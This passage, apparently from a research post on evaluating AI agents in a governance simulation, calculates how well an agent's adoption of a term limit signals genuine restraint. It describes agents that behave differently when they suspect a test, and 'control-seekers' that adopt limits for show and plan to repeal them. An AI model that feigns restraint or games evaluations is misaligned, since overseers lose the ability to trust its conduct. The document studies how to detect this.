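A hypothetical calculation shows how much cues matter. Suppose a warden that could rule for life adopts a term limit. It might be restrained, meaning it would accept limits without prompting, or it might just be following cues. Before it acts, both seem equally likely, so we can imagine 100 wardens of each kind.

In one version of the experiment, the prompt mentions that well-run lakes change their warden regularly. With that hint, 90 of the restrained wardens and 80 of the cue-followers adopt a term limit. Restrained wardens make up 53% of those 170, so seeing a warden adopt a term limit raises the probability that it is restrained by only three percentage points.

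In another version, the prompt gives no hint. Some restrained wardens now fail to think of a term limit, so only 70 adopt one, but the number of cue-followers who adopt one falls to 20. Of these 90 adopters, 70 are restrained, or 78%. This version produces fewer term limits, but adopting one is much better evidence that a warden is restrained.

With the hint, 10 restrained wardens and 20 cue-followers decline to adopt a term limit, so the chance that a warden who declines is restrained falls to 33%. A refusal is more informative than an adoption in that version, because nearly every warden adopts a limit.

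Removing the hint may help much less if agents suspect a test. If 50 cue-followers adopt a term limit instead of 20 because they guess that the experiment is about good government, the chance that an adopter is restrained falls from 78% to 58%. Rerunning the same prompt would not help much if the model gives nearly the same answer every time, as some models did in SovSim.

A third kind of warden might want control and adopt a term limit for show, planning to repeal it later. Suppose there are also 100 of these control-seekers, and 40 of them adopt a limit without a hint. There are now 130 adopters, of which 70, or 54%, are restrained. All of them could still repeal the limit when their terms end. Suppose 90% of the restrained adopters leave on time, along with half of the 20 cue-followers and 5% of the 40 control-seekers. Then 63 of the 75 wardens that leave are restrained, so a warden that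 leaves has an 84% chance of being restrained.
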